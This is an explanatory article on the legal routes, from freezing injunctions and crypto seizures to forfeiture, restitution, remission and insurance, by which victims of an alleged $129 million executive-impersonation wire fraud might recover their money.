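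American prosecutors can ask another country to freeze an account through mutual legal assistance, but the request can take months, and the holder can empty the account in an afternoon. Police therefore usually need to arrange the first freeze informally, and the formal request then keeps it in place. If the money has moved to a second country, they have to repeat the process there.

If criminal money went into an account at a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, American prosecutors can also take the more aggressive step of seizing an equal amount from the correspondent account. They do not have to show that those particular dollars came from the victim. But the foreign bank can contest the seizure as an owner of the seized funds if it had already paid the money out to its customer, which makes this option much less useful after a conversion. Prosecutors also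 need approval from senior officials, because seizing a foreign bank's money can cause diplomatic trouble.

Without waiting for prosecutors, a victim company can ask a civil court for a freezing injunction, which orders a person not to move assets during a lawsuit. In *CLM v CLN* (2022), Singapore's High Court granted injunctions over stolen cryptocurrency against unidentified thieves. A victim whose money passed through Singapore could try to get a similar injunction. It would need a strong enough claim, evidence that the assets might disappear, and money for lawyers. It would also usually have to promise to pay damages if the injunction turned out to be wrong.

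Federal courts in the United States have less power to freeze assets. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that they could not freeze a defendant's general assets before judgment just to protect a claim for damages. A company that could trace its own money into a particular account or wallet would have a better chance of getting a freeze.

### Seizing cryptocurrency

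Once the money has been converted into cryptocurrency, recovering it depends mainly on who can move the coins. If the coins are at an exchange, the exchange can move them because it holds the keys. American investigators can get a seizure warrant by showing a judge probable cause to believe that the coins are subject to forfeiture, and an American exchange has to comply. Many foreign exchanges will briefly freeze coins if police ask, but investigators may need a local court order to seize them.

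Investigators usually need the keys to a private wallet to seize the coins in it, but major stablecoin issuers can block an address. An issuer can then destroy the blocked coins and create the same number in a government-controlled wallet, without the holder's keys. In June 2025 the Justice Department sued to forfeit about $225 million in Tether's stablecoin that it had linked to investment scams, and it thanked Tether for its help.

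Authorities can freeze cryptocurrency quickly once they know which addresses hold it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) reports that a task force restrained $52 million in laundered cryptocurrency in one day. Finding the coins probably took much longer.

Freezing coins does not settle who gets them. PYMNTS's *Feds Move to Seize $25 Million in Crypto From Scammers* (2026) reports that authorities hoped to recover the $25 million, which they had linked to romance and investment scams. Before victims can be paid, prosecutors have to win a forfeiture case, and other people may also claim the coins.

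### Forfeiture after a conviction

In *criminal forfeiture*, a judge takes property from a convicted defendant as part of the sentence. Prosecutors have to show that the property more likely than not has the required connection to the crime, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for the crime itself.

The laundering counts could allow the government to take more property than the fraud counts alone. A fraud conviction allows it to take the proceeds of the fraud, while a laundering conviction extends to all property "involved in" the laundering, which can include legitimate money that someone mixed with the proceeds to help disguise them. If a defendant combined $2 million of a victim's money with $1 million from an honest business for that purpose, the government could seek the whole $3 million.

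The process is slow. *United States v. Gupta* (2026) concerns a murder-for-hire and laundering case in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The preliminary forfeiture order came in April 2026, 18 months after the October 2024 superseding indictment that included a forfeiture allegation, even though Gupta was already in American custody and consented to the order. In the impersonation case, prosecutors first have to get the defendants to New York.

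When prosecutors cannot find the original property, they can ask for a *money judgment*, which makes the defendant owe the government a fixed sum. In *United States v. Michel* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government asked for a personal money judgment of $64,923,226.40 against one defendant. Such a judgment can far exceed what the defendant owns, so the amount is a poor predictor of how much the government will collect.

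Each of the three men might owe much less than $129 million. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a drug forfeiture law required a defendant to give up only what he himself had obtained, not what his partner had received. Lower courts have disagreed about how far this rule applies to other crimes. If it applies here, prosecutors would need to know how the group divided the cryptocurrency.

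### Taking other property instead

If a defendant has spent the proceeds, moved them abroad or mixed them with other money so that they are hard to separate, a judge can order the forfeiture of *substitute assets*, which are other property the defendant owns, up to the same value. These assets need no connection with the crime. Prosecutors must show that the defendant's actions made the original property unavailable. Moving cryptocurrency to a wallet that investigators cannot open could meet that condition.

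If Sheetrit is convicted and owes a money judgment, but the proceeds have disappeared, a judge could order him to give up his luxury cars as substitute assets, even if he bought them with legitimate money.

Under one exception, the government generally cannot take substitute assets from a launderer who only handled the money for others and did not keep it. The exception does not apply if the launderer carried out at least three separate transactions totalling $100,000 or more within twelve months. At the scale alleged here, three cryptocurrency purchases would easily exceed that amount, but prosecutors would have to connect each one to the defendant.

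Timing is a bigger weakness, because federal courts in New York generally do not let prosecutors freeze substitute assets before a conviction. A defendant could sell a house before then. If the house is in Spain or Dubai, prosecutors would also need a local court to enforce the American order.

### Forfeiture without a conviction

In *civil forfeiture*, the government sues the property itself. It must show that the property is more likely than not connected with a crime, but does not need to convict anyone. Civil forfeiture would be the obvious choice if prosecutors had found cryptocurrency and a Spanish or British court refused extradition. People who claim the property can contest the case, and an owner who did not know about the crime can keep it.

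Prosecutors can file a civil suit to forfeit assets at the same time as criminal charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* announced an action to forfeit about $15 billion in bitcoin alongside the indictment of Chen Zhi, the founder of a Cambodian conglomerate. Chen was still at large, but the United States already held the bitcoin. Nothing published suggests that it holds any bitcoin from the impersonation case.

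People who stay abroad to avoid prosecution can lose the right to contest a civil forfeiture. In *United States v. Batato* (2016), a federal appeals court in Virginia applied this rule to the internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom and others who were fighting extradition from New Zealand. Prosecutors might make the same argument against a defendant who resisted extradition from Spain or the United Kingdom. The court would have to decide whether the defendant was staying away to avoid the charges. The rule does not apply to people whom another country is holding for crimes committed there.

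### Restitution

*Restitution* is a sentencing order that a convicted defendant repay the victims' losses. For fraud, the judge generally has to order the full amount, even if the defendant cannot pay. Prosecutors again have to show that their figure for each victim's loss is more likely than not correct, which the wire records should make fairly simple. The defendant owes the amount lost rather than a particular asset, so it does not matter whether the money became bitcoin or passed through several countries.

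A judge can make several defendants liable for the same loss, but a victim cannot collect it twice. The British company is as eligible for restitution as the American ones. However, a victim cannot always recover everything the fraud cost it. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the restitution law did not cover the cost of a company's private investigation into a fraud.

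Collecting restitution is much harder than getting the order. The U.S. Government Accountability Office found that offenders owed $110 billion in federal restitution at the end of the 2016 fiscal year, and that prosecutors had classified $100 billion of it as uncollectible. The obligation lasts for at least 20 years after the defendant leaves prison, so prosecutors can still collect if hidden money turns up in that time. But a former prisoner on an ordinary salary could never repay tens of millions of dollars.

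### From the government to the victims

Forfeited property belongs to the government, and victims have no automatic right to it. Through a process called *remission*, they can apply to the Justice Department for the money by showing that the crime directly caused their financial loss, that they did not knowingly contribute to it, and that nobody else has compensated them. Prosecutors can also ask the department to use forfeited money to pay a restitution order, which saves victims from filing separate applications. In both cases, the department decides whether to release the money.

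If the forfeited money doesn't cover all the losses, the victims usually share it in proportion to what they lost. If the government forfeited $30 million and the victims had valid claims for the full $129 million, each would receive about 23 cents per dollar lost. The British company would get about $2.7 million of its $11.6 million, and the Rhode Island bank about $620,000 of its $2.7 million.

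A rise in the price of bitcoin could leave more than enough to repay every victim. Remission covers victims' losses but generally excludes interest and legal fees, so the government could keep a surplus. A company that traced its money to particular coins might recover more by claiming the coins themselves. In *Willis Management (Vermont) v. United States* (2011), the federal appeals court for New York accepted that a victim's claim to traced property could defeat the government's in some circumstances.

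Foreign governments may also keep part of what they help recover. The United States negotiates how to share forfeited property with countries that assisted it, so what the victims get back depends partly on agreements they are not party to.

Insurance can be much quicker. In 2014 someone impersonating the president of Medidata, an American software company, emailed an accounts employee about a confidential acquisition, and someone posing as a lawyer then demanded a transfer. Medidata wired nearly $4.8 million to a bank account in China. Its insurer refused to pay, but a federal judge in Manhattan ruled for Medidata in 2017, and the appeals court agreed in 2018. The fraud was very similar to the one alleged in the $129 million case, but did not involve AI.

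Many insurance policies now have a separate limit for this type of fraud, often well below the several million dollars lost by each victim whose loss was published. An insurer's payment recovers nothing from the criminals. The insurer can generally claim a share of later restitution, but the judge must order the victim's remaining losses repaid first.

### Singapore and Ohio

In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore joined a video call with people who appeared to be the company's senior executives. The faces were AI imitations, and the director sent about $499,000 to the fraudsters. They then asked for another $1.4 million, which made the director suspicious. Most of the money had already moved to Hong Kong, but police there and in Singapore secured it within days.

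The deception resembled the one alleged in New York, but the money could be recovered mainly because it was still in bank accounts. The fraudsters' second request also exposed them early. If they had stopped after the first payment, the director might not have noticed the fraud until they had converted the money. The police in Singapore and Hong Kong also already had a direct channel for stopping scam payments, so they did not have to wait for a formal request.

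The result was much worse in an Ohio email fraud case involving about $215 million. Reports mention about $1.2 million in seized assets, or less than 0.6% of the total. At the same rate, the victims in the New York case would recover about $720,000 between them.

That would be too pessimistic as a forecast, because seized assets are only part of a recovery and may not include wires that banks recalled, money frozen before the arrests, or anything the defendants later pay. The Ohio figure is also no guide to how much an investigation could recover from a stablecoin wallet.
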